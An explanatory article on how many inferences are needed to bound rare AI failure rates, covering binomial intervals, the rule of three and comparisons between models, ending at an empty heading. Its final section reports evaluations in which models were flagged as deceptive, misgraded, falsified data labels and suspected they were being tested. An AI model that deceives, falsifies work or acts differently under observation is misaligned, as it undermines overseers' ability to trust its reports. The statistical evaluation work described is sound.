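# Estimating rare failure rates of AI models: how confidence bounds narrow as the number of inferences grows, under uniform sampling and its alternatives

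## What a failure rate is and what counts as the cost of measuring it

The failure rate of an AI model is the probability that its output counts as a failure under stated conditions. A failure can be a wrong answer to a sum, a harmful reply to a request the model should have refused, or whatever else the testers have chosen to count. On tasks that capable models handle well, the rate is often far below one in a hundred. Estimating a probability that small is a rare-event problem, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points to many methods for it in statistical physics and computational chemistry. The main obstacle is the number of outputs a tester must generate to see even a few failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses produces, on average, 99,999 successes for every failure.

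Accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% look much the same on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), but over a million uses they mean about 1,000 failures and 10 failures respectively. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model with 99.9% accuracy gets one question wrong on average and has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model's accuracy is above 99.9%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 99.9441% on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, which still leaves 559 violations per million queries.

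Present traffic makes such rates matter. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each message were one use, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 2.5 million failures a day, and a rate of 0.001% would mean 25,000. The service had over 700 million weekly users then; OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion across its products. At the same number of messages per user, even a rate of one in a billion would produce about four failures a day. (No real product has a single rate for all its messages, so these figures only convey the scale.)

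### The rate depends on the distribution

Let P be the distribution that inputs come from, and let f(Z) equal 1 when the model fails on input Z and 0 when it succeeds. The failure rate is

μ = E[Pr(f(Z) = 1)], with Z drawn from P.

The failure rate is the probability of failure on each input, averaged over inputs in the proportions given by P. A model's failure rate is therefore defined only for a particular P.

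Kim and colleagues state their P exactly. They turn word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling the blanks gives about 100,000 variants per template, and P gives every variant the same probability. Their μ is therefore the failure rate on those variants, which may differ from the rate on the problems pupils actually type in.

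The choice of P can change the failure rate substantially, as one of their templates, about a juggler with coloured balls, shows. When gpt-oss-20b is run at low reasoning effort, about 82% of its failures on this template occur when the fraction of blue balls is 2/7. The same model would fail at roughly a fifth of the measured rate for users whose questions never included that fraction, and at a far higher rate for users whose questions always did.

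Evaluators often shift P on purpose. OpenAI built the safety benchmarks in its GPT-5.6 system card around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." A hard set is useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a model fails in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, think most pre-release evaluations share this weakness. They instead take real conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening, and have the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, among kinds of bad behaviour whose rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A baseline of challenging prompts did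 so 54% of the time, barely above chance.

Conversations collected by someone else are a rougher substitute for production traffic. OpenAI also measured failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared them with rates in its own traffic. The two were correlated across four orders of magnitude, but 95% of the predictions from WildChat fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about eleven in either direction. An evaluator could estimate the WildChat rate to within 1% and still be wrong about the production rate by a factor of five or ten.

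Adversaries also change P. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that rarity is relative, because jailbreaks (prompts that people write to defeat a model's safety training) can make a previously negligible failure common.

Even an ordinary benchmark can be used to estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the set. Most people who quote a failure rate want it to apply to the whole population of similar questions.

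### Two sources of failure

Some inputs reliably trigger failure. On one GSM8K template, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly gets 35 × 43 wrong, and variants with the value 35 make up 81% of its failures on that template.

Other failures come from chance in the output. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and normally picks each token at random from a distribution over possible next tokens, so one prompt can produce a safe reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The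 74.0% is the share of requests with any harmful answer, not the rate of harmful answers, which may be a few in 10,000 or less for many of those requests.

For a fixed prompt, the failure rate is the probability that a randomly sampled output is a failure. The distribution over outputs depends on the model and its sampling settings, so a reported rate should state both. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this definition for both benign and adversarial prompts. Averaging this rate over prompts, weighted by P, gives μ in the formula above.

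In practice, both sources contribute to the failure rate, and their shares depend on how a developer uses the model. Kim and colleagues have the model answer each question several times and take the majority answer. This removes most slips that occur in one answer out of ten, but not mistakes that the model makes nearly every time. Their μ is the failure rate of the majority answer, which can differ a good deal from the rate for single answers.

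### From a count to an interval

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 cases independently from P, runs the model on each and finds 12 failures. This is uniform sampling, also called naive or direct Monte Carlo, which draws cases from P itself and gives every failure equal weight. Inputs that are common under P are also common in the test, so "uniform" does not mean that all inputs are equally likely.

An estimator is the rule that turns the data into a number. Here it is the share of failures, 12/10,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12%. A colleague who repeated the test with 10,000 fresh cases would probably not find 12 again, but perhaps 9 or 16. Variance is the usual measure of that scatter: the average squared distance from the mean. For a single case scored 0 or 1 it equals μ(1 − μ), about 0.0012 in this example, and averaging over n independent cases divides it by n. The standard error is the square root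 of the result:

√(0.0012 × 0.9988 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00035, or 0.035 percentage points.

This standard error corresponds to about 3.5 failures either way in 10,000 inferences. Dividing the standard error by the failure rate gives the relative standard error (RSE), which is 29% here. So even with 10,000 inferences, the estimate is typically off by more than a quarter of the true failure rate.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest method for a 99% interval extends 2.58 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.031% to 0.209%. The top of this range is nearly seven times the bottom. The method is rough with only 12 failures, and better ones exist. The "99%" describes the method, not this particular range. If many testers repeated the whole measurement, 99% of their intervals should contain the true rate. Coverage is the percentage of intervals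 that actually contain it. Kim and colleagues check coverage by drawing 100 independent sets of cases, computing an interval from each, and counting how many contain a reference rate, which is a separate estimate of the true rate that takes much more computation.

The count of 12 carries no information about where the failures came from. Imagine a model that always fails on 12 inputs in every 10,000 and never on the rest, and another that fails on every input with probability 0.12%. One output from each of 10,000 fresh inputs gives the same statistics for both models. The difference appears when the tester runs the same 10,000 inputs again. The model with 12 bad inputs fails on exactly those, while the other fails on a new random handful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts this as a sum:

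total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between inputs, and prediction variance comes from different answers to the same input. Repeated runs on one fixed set of inputs measure only prediction variance. For the model with 12 bad inputs, every run would give the same result, but the estimate of its failure rate would still be imprecise because another 10,000 inputs could easily have included 8 or 17 bad ones.

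### What a tester pays for

The effort of measuring a failure rate is usually counted in inferences, where one inference means drawing and judging one test case. If a system combines several outputs into one answer, for example by voting, each output is called a generation, and one inference takes several generations. Kim and colleagues count one inference per question whether the vote uses 4 generations or 24. At 24 generations per inference, a million inferences would take 24 million generations.

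The study ran fewer generations than that, because it stored between 16 and 40 for each variant, depending on the model, and drew votes at random from the store. With about 100,000 variants and 40 stored generations each, one template takes about four million generations. Reusing them is sensible in a study that repeats every measurement a hundred times. A reader comparing inference counts across studies has to check whether each study counts generations or votes drawn from a store.

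Model providers charge for generations by the token. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, one generation with a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer costs 5.5 cents, so the test with 10,000 cases costs $550. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with an RSE of 10% requires ten million inferences. Those would cost $550,000, or $8.8 million with 16 votes per question. Models that reason at length before answering would cost even more.

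A person or a program then has to label each output. When the correct answer is a known number, a program can check the output with very little compute. Harm is harder to recognise, so Angell and colleagues use a judge model that scores each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. For 313 requests with 10,000 answers each, the judge has to score 3.13 million outputs per model. A person who needed one minute per label would take 167 hours to label 10,000 outputs and could not feasibly label all 3.13 million. The judge and its threshold are also part of the definition of failure. Moving the threshold changes μ, and the judge's errors distort the estimate however many inferences the tester runs.

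The inference budget includes inferences used for preparation. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Finding such a distribution takes some inferences, and a fair comparison with uniform sampling includes them.

### Why precision is relative at low rates

People often state a test's precision in percentage points, which works well for ordinary accuracy scores but not for rare failures. A margin of ±0.1 percentage points around a failure rate of 10% gives a narrow range, from 9.9% to 10.1%. Around a rate of 0.001%, or 10 failures per million, the same margin gives a range from zero to 0.101%, or about 1,000 failures per million.

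| True failure rate | Failures per million | Range at ±0.1 percentage points | Range at ±10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 to 101,000 | 90,000 to 110,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 to 11,000 | 9,000 to 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 to 2,000 | 900 to 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0 to 1,010 | 9 to 11 |

The expected number of failures is μ multiplied by the number of uses. An estimate of μ that is 10% too low therefore leads a developer to expect 10% too few incidents, whatever the failure rate or volume of traffic. The proportional effect of an error in percentage points, however, depends on μ. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adds that the probabilities of interest span many orders of magnitude and that errors in both directions are harmful, because an estimate that is too low can cause auditors to miss a real problem and one that is too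 high can lead them to pursue a trivial one.

Absolute margins can also hide differences between models. On one template, with 16 votes per question, Kim and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The gap of less than 0.04 percentage points is too small to detect with a margin of ±0.1 percentage points, but the Qwen model's rate is 2.4 times as high, or 360 more failures per million.

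High relative precision is not always worth the inferences it requires. A developer who will release a model if its failure rate is below 0.1% needs only an upper bound below that threshold, and it does not matter whether the rate is 0.001% or 0.005%. Different kinds of failure also don't need the same RSE when the aim is to count all failures together. A 10% error on a failure with a rate of 1% amounts to 1,000 cases per million, a hundred times the whole contribution of a failure with a rate of 0.001%. The reason to measure the rarer failure well is then its severity. The RSE also cannot be computed if the test finds no failures, because the estimated rate is then zero and the RSE is calculated by dividing by that rate.

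## How many inferences uniform sampling needs

A test with 12 failures in 10,000 cases estimates the failure rate with a typical error of more than a quarter of that rate. The number of cases needed depends on how much the failure count varies from one test to the next. Under uniform sampling, that variation depends only on the failure rate and the number of cases.

### From the failure count to the interval width

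Under uniform sampling, each case is an independent trial that fails with probability μ. The number of failures X in n cases therefore has a binomial distribution:

Pr(X = k) = C(n, k) · μ^k · (1 − μ)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases fail. A single case counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, so its mean is μ. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of its square is also μ, and its variance is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). The variances of independent cases add up, which gives nμ(1 − μ) for the count. The estimated rate is X/n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². Taking the square root gives

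standard error = √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

A confidence interval extends z standard errors on either side of the estimate, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Its full width is

W = 2z · √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and so n = 4z² · μ(1 − μ)/W².

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the 99% confidence interval is about 0.163 percentage points wide after 10,000 inferences, 0.081 after 40,000, and 0.016 after a million. Halving the width takes four times as many inferences, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many. Within a single test, each additional inference narrows the interval less than the one before.

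The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so the method works equally well for a template with a few thousand variants and for all the prompts that people might type. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) lists this kind of generality as the strength of direct Monte Carlo and slow convergence as its weakness.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten runs of each of 1,000 prompts give 10,000 outputs, but if failures depend only on the prompt, the effective n is 1,000 and the computed standard error is too small by a factor of about three.

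### Relative precision depends on the number of failures

Dividing the standard error by μ gives a formula for the RSE:

RSE = √((1 − μ)/(nμ)).

For a single case, the standard deviation divided by the failure rate μ is √((1 − μ)/μ). *Safe Start* (2026) uses this ratio to explain why direct sampling does badly on rare events, since the required sample size grows with the square of the ratio. At μ = 10⁻⁵ the ratio is about 316. Averaging over n cases divides it by √n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes a √n of about 3,160, or about ten million cases.

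When μ is small, 1 − μ is almost 1 and the formula simplifies to

RSE ≈ 1/√(nμ).

The product nμ is the expected number of failures. A test that finds about 100 failures has an RSE of about 10%, whether it took 10,000 inferences to find them or 100 billion. An RSE of 1% takes 10,000 failures. Solving for n gives the budget:

n ≈ 1/(μ · RSE²).

| Failure rate μ | RSE 30% (about 11 failures) | RSE 10% (about 100 failures) | RSE 1% (about 10,000 failures) |
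|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1,100 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 11,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 110,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 110 million | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 11 billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |

When the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, uniform sampling needs ten times as many outputs to estimate it with the same relative precision. The rarest events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* have probabilities of about 10⁻⁹, and estimating one of these probabilities with a relative standard error (RSE) of 10% would take 100 billion outputs. That is about 40 days of ChatGPT messages at the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion a day.

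Kim and colleagues reach their figure of ten million inferences for μ = 10⁻⁵ by starting from a standard error of 10⁻⁶:

n ≈ μ/(standard error)² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷.

That standard error is a tenth of the rate, which is a relative standard error (RSE) of 10%. An RSE of 1% requires a standard error of 10⁻⁷, which raises n to 10⁹ and the cost at GPT-6 Astra's prices from $550,000 to $55 million. Kim and colleagues use a billion cases for each of their reference rates, but they can afford to only because they draw the votes from stored outputs.

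To turn an RSE into a 99% interval, multiply it by 2.58. An RSE of 10% means about ±26% of the rate, 30% means ±77%, and 1% means ±2.6%. For a true rate of 10 failures per million, typical intervals would be:

- 2.3 to 17.7 per million at an RSE of 30%
- 7.4 to 12.6 per million at 10%
- 9.7 to 10.3 per million at 1%

The interval at 30% is only rough because the distribution of such a small count is skewed, so an exact interval is better there.

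A tester needs about 380 failures to get a ±10% interval at 95% confidence, and about 660 at 99%. The margin and the confidence level have to be stated together, because the same 100 failures give ±10% at 68% confidence, ±20% at 95%, and ±26% at 99%.

With fewer than about 1/μ inferences, most tests find no failures. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering with a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In 30 simulated tests of 4,000 samples each, 29 found no failures. The remaining test found one, so its estimate was 1/4,000, about 17 times the true probability.

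### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models is a different problem from measuring each one well. The tester needs an interval for the difference between the rates that excludes zero. If each model runs on its own n cases, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√((μ₁(1 − μ₁) + μ₂(1 − μ₂))/n).

The rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% that Kim and colleagues found differ by 0.00036. Setting this equal to 2.58 standard errors gives

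n = 2.58² × (0.000254 + 0.000614)/0.00036² ≈ 44,000 cases for each model.

At that sample size, the tester would expect about 11 failures from the better model and 27 from the worse one. Both estimated rates would be imprecise, with RSEs of about 30% and 19%, but the gap between them is large enough that this hardly matters for telling which model is better.

The number of cases needed rises quickly as the gap between two models' failure rates shrinks. A third model in the same study had a rate of 0.0328%, about 1.3 times the best model's. Distinguishing it from the best model takes about 705,000 cases per model, 16 times as many.

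Even these numbers are too low for planning. With 44,000 cases per model, the *expected* difference is exactly at the detection threshold, so the observed difference will fall below it about half the time, and the tester will miss a real difference. The test's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, is therefore only about 50%. Raising it to 80% takes about 78,000 cases per model, and 90% takes about 100,000.

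Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach the threshold. In the test with 44,000 cases, an observed difference counts as a detection only if it is at least as large as the true one, so detected differences are about 31% too large on average. A developer who repeats a small comparison until it reaches the threshold will therefore tend to overstate the gap.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing a power calculation before commissioning an evaluation. It also describes the reverse calculation, which takes a fixed number of cases and gives the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. With 10,000 cases per model, 99% confidence and 80% power, the test could reliably distinguish a model with a failure rate of 0.0254% only from one with a rate of roughly 0.18% or more, about seven times as high. If such a test finds no significant difference, the second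 model could still fail several times as often as the first.

The number of inferences needed also depends on how the two models are compared and whether they run on the same inputs. Some testers compute a separate 99% interval for each model and call the models different only if the intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference directly, and it raises the 44,000 to about 85,000. Running both models on the same inputs can reduce the number, because shared failures cancel out in the difference. If the worse model failed on every input where the better one failed, about 18,000 shared inputs would be enough, but sharing inputs would not help if the models never failed on the same input.

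### Planning when the rate is unknown

All these budgets depend on μ, the number the tester is trying to find. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews ways around this problem. A common one is to get a rough value of μ from a first run, then use it to set the length of a second run.

Suppose a tester wants an RSE of 10% and guesses from an earlier version of the model that μ is 0.1%. The formula gives 100,000 inferences. Instead of committing to all of them, the tester runs 20,000, expecting 20 failures, and finds 6. The revised estimate is 0.03%, and the revised budget is

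1/(0.0003 × 0.1²) ≈ 333,000 inferences.

Six failures are a weak basis for planning, with an RSE of about 41%. If the true rate is one standard error below the estimate, at about 0.018%, the budget rises to roughly 560,000 inferences. A sensible tester would set aside money for the larger number, continue to perhaps 100,000 inferences, and then revise again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises estimating the sample size from a small early run and then adding a margin.

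If the guess is off by a factor of ten, the RSE changes by only a factor of about three. If the true rate is ten times lower than the guess and the tester never revises the plan, the RSE is 32% instead of 10%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the RSE is about 3%, and the tester has run ten times as many inferences as needed for 10%.

There is no general rule for how long the first run should be. Wu and Kawai note that its length affects both the number of cases required and the coverage of the final interval. In the strictest design, the tester uses the first run only to choose n and computes the final estimate from fresh cases, so the ordinary formulas apply without adjustment. In the example above, discarding the first 20,000 cases would add about 6% to the budget of 333,000.

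Sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, instead of planning the sample size in advance, can go badly wrong when failures are rare. After 100 successes and no failures, the estimated variance is zero, so the simple interval has zero width and sampling stops. Wu and Kawai warn more generally that such rules can stop too early when the first results happen to vary unusually little.

A safer rule is to keep going until the test has found a fixed number of failures, r. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, give the standard estimate for a test that reaches its r-th failure on case N:

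estimated rate = (r − 1)/(N − 1).

The subtraction is needed because the last case is always a failure, which would make r/N too high on average. For r of at least 3, the variance divided by μ² is below 1/(r − 2) whatever the true rate is, so waiting for 102 failures guarantees an RSE below 10%. The tester no longer has to guess the rate, but does not know in advance how many inferences the test will take. The expected number is r/μ, which for 102 failures is 102,000 at a rate of 0.1% and 10.2 million at 10⁻⁵. The tester therefore also needs a cap on the number of inferences, and a plan for what to report if the test reaches the cap before the 102nd failure.

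Mendo and Hernando also work out the best possible guarantee for any estimator of this type. With 17 failures, a tester can be 90% confident that the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. With 10 failures, the best possible guarantee at 95% confidence is a factor of 1.88. Both are more than precise enough to tell whether a failure happens once in a thousand uses or once in a million.

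Guarantees for narrow margins cost more. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) proves that the share of failures is within a fraction β of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the tester stops once the number of failures exceeds

(1 + β) · ln(2/δ)/((1 + β) · ln(1 + β) − β).

Estimating the failure rate to within ±10% at 99% confidence (β = 0.1, δ = 0.01) requires 1,204 failures. The normal approximation gave about 660. The requirement is higher here because the guarantee holds for every μ and does not rely on an approximation.

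No fixed number of inferences can give the same kind of relative guarantee, since for any n there are rates so low that the test will almost certainly find no failures. A fixed n can guarantee an *absolute* margin, but it has to be large. Wu and Kawai describe a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, that sets n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) for a margin of ±ε. At ±0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, this requires about 2.6 million inferences. If the true rate is 0.1%, the normal formula gives about 6,600 for the same margin. The Hoeffding figure is larger because it has to work for any rate, including 50%, where the variance is largest, so it doesn't shrink when failures are rare.

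### When trials take physical time

A developer can at least consider sampling ten million outputs from a language model, but running that many trials is harder with robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) test a controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, on uneven ground. The controller's failure rate is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, so uniform sampling would find about one failure per 2,800 trials and need about 280,000 trials to find 100.

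He and colleagues run these trials in a physics simulator, with 1,500 processes in parallel. On a real robot, at an assumed one minute per trial, observing a single failure would take about 47 hours of continuous running. Reaching an RSE of 10% would take 194 days, not counting repairs or the time to return the robot to its starting point. Ten robots would cut this to about three weeks.

Their experiment on real hardware was much smaller, with 50 trials in which a robot arm had to place a banana on a plate. They chose the trials by importance sampling because uniform sampling would have produced few failures. They estimated the original controller's failure rate at 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.22% to 16.72%, and the improved system's at 3.72%, with an interval from 1.31% to 6.63%. With 50 uniformly sampled trials, a true rate of 3.72% would produce about two failures on average and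 an RSE of 72%. Reducing the RSE to 10% would take about 2,600 uniform trials.

As a controller improves, its failure rate becomes even harder to measure. In simulation, He and colleagues reduced the Go2's failure rate from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. The better controller fails about once in 6,800 trials, so measuring its rate to the same relative precision takes 2.4 times as many trials. Even a 50% chance of showing, at 99% confidence, that it is better than the old one would require about 75,000 uniformly sampled trials of each controller. Running all 150,000 trials on one real robot, at a minute each, would take 104 days.

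## Confidence bounds when few failures or none are seen

Many tests find only a few failures, and the simple interval, which extends a fixed number of standard errors on either side of the estimate, is then unreliable. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 3 failures in 90 safety cases with Claude. The estimated rate is 3.3% and its standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the simple 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 7.0%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails.

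In a large test, the lower limit of the simple 95% interval falls below zero when there are 3 or fewer failures, and that of the 99% interval when there are 6 or fewer. The simple interval is symmetric, while a failure count with a small average can land far above that average but never below zero.

### Exact intervals

The standard remedy is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which uses the binomial distribution itself. After k failures in n cases, the 95% limits are:

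- **Upper limit:** the failure rate at which a test of n cases would find k or fewer failures 2.5% of the time.
- **Lower limit:** the failure rate at which it would find k or more failures 2.5% of the time, or zero if k is zero.

For 3 failures in 90 cases this gives 0.69% to 9.43%, which is the interval that *PresenceBench* reports.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the upper limit falls below the true failure rate at most 2.5% of the time, for any failure rate and any number of cases. The limit is too low only when the observed count is among the lowest counts that the true rate would produce, and those counts have a combined probability of at most 2.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the combined probability is usually less than 2.5%, so exact intervals tend to be somewhat wider than necessary.

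When failures are rare and the number of inferences, n, is large, the confidence limits on the expected number of failures depend almost entirely on the observed count. Dividing these limits by n gives the limits on the failure rate.

| Failures observed | Simple 95% limits | Exact 95% limits | Exact width relative to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.69 | undefined |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 555% |
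| 3 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 272% |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 136% |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 75% |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 40% |

The simple limits are both too low when failures are few, but the error hardly matters once there are 100 failures. For the earlier test with 12 failures in 10,000 cases, the exact 99% interval is 0.049% to 0.241%, while the simple method gives 0.031% to 0.209%.

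### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate rate μ instead of the observed share. It includes every μ for which the observed share lies within z · √(μ(1 − μ)/n) of μ. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 3 failures in 90 cases, Wilson gives 1.1% to 9.3% and the Bayesian method gives 1.2% to 9.3%. Both upper limits are close to the exact one.

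*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in very small tests, while the exact interval was too wide, so the paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

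That recommendation carries over poorly to rare failures. The simulation drew each model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1, so only about one simulated model in a hundred failed less than 1% of the time. Good average coverage can hide poor coverage at such low rates. If the expected number of failures in a test is 0.17, the test finds none 84% of the time, and the Wilson interval then contains the true rate. A single failure is enough to put the lower limit at about 0.18/n, just above the true rate of 0.17/n, so coverage is 84% instead of 95%. The Bayesian interval starts at about 0.025/n even when there are no failures, so in a test of 1,000 cases it can never contain a true rate of one in 100,000.

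Both misses occur at the lower end. Someone who wants to show that a model is safe needs only an upper limit, and the exact one is the natural choice because its coverage is never below the stated level.

### The rule of three

With no failures, the exact upper limit has a simple formula. A model with failure rate μ gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − μ)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

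(1 − μ)^n = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, while the 3.69 in the table allows only 2.5% there. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. It takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published sets of harmful requests. If a model passes all 520 prompts of AdvBench, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 uses. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would still pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time.

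Kim and colleagues report a 99% upper bound of 5.30 × 10⁻⁶ for models with no failures in a million draws. The formula gives the same number if the 1% risk is split equally between the two sides: −ln(0.005)/1,000,000 = 5.30 × 10⁻⁶. A one-sided 99% bound would be 4.61 × 10⁻⁶.

However, the million draws reuse stored outputs. For gpt-oss-20b, there are 40 stored answers to each of about 100,000 variants. That is enough for five separate votes of eight answers per variant, or about 500,000 votes in all. Counting only those votes gives a bound of 1.06 × 10⁻⁵, twice the published one. Drawing more times from the stored answers would lower the calculated bound further without adding information about the model.

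When no failures are seen, Bayesian limits are sensitive to the prior. The uniform prior gives nearly the same 95% upper limit as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and its limit is 1.92/n, about a third lower. A report that uses a Bayesian limit should therefore name the prior.

### Published safety results

An estimated failure rate near zero is hard to interpret without the number of cases tested. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* that estimates for mature self-driving systems are often near zero and can mislead decision-makers when the variance is large. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and cases for a yes-or-no measure of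 harm.

When developers publish counts, readers can calculate the bounds themselves. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite two examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In OpenAI's test of its o1 model, a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. In a study of training against scheming, Schoen and colleagues saw no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs.

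For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The card also includes a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had GPT-6 Astra label data for a simulated research project. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause.

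| Result | Failures | Cases | 95% limits on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, flagged as deceptive | about 170 | 100,000 | 0.145% to 0.198% |
| o4-mini, misgrading | 0 | 2,800 | below 0.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, severity 3 or higher | 73 | 54,218 | 0.106% to 0.169% |
| GPT-6 Astra, severity 3 or higher | 34 | 54,218 | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| GPT-6 Astra, severity 4 | 0 | 54,218 | below 0.0055% |
| GPT-6 Astra, false labels, ordinary prompt | 17 | 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
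| GPT-6 Astra, false labels, harm explained | 0 | 20,000 | below 0.015% |

The o1 estimate is precise, with a relative standard error of about 8%. The o4-mini result is compatible with a failure rate of zero and also with one failure in 1,000 runs. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than its predecessor, and the 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 69% if the two counts are independent. It had no severity 4 cases, but that result is still compatible with a rate of up to 55 per million similar tasks.

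The two false-label results clearly differ. Even at a rate of 0.10%, the lower limit, the model would have falsified labels in about 20 of the 20,000 runs with the explanation. Apollo still considers such low rates weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment, partly because the model's reasoning so often included remarks that it might be in a test.

For some zeros in the card, the accompanying text doesn't give the number of runs. For example, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a safety monitor that had blocked a command in one test. No failures in 100 runs would limit the rate to about 3%, and none in 10,000 runs would limit it to 0.03%, so a reader can't tell how tightly the result bounds the failure rate. OpenAI cautions that a clean result in these tests does not guarantee that GPT-6 Astra will obey other restrictions in other settings.

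### Why two clean results cannot be ranked

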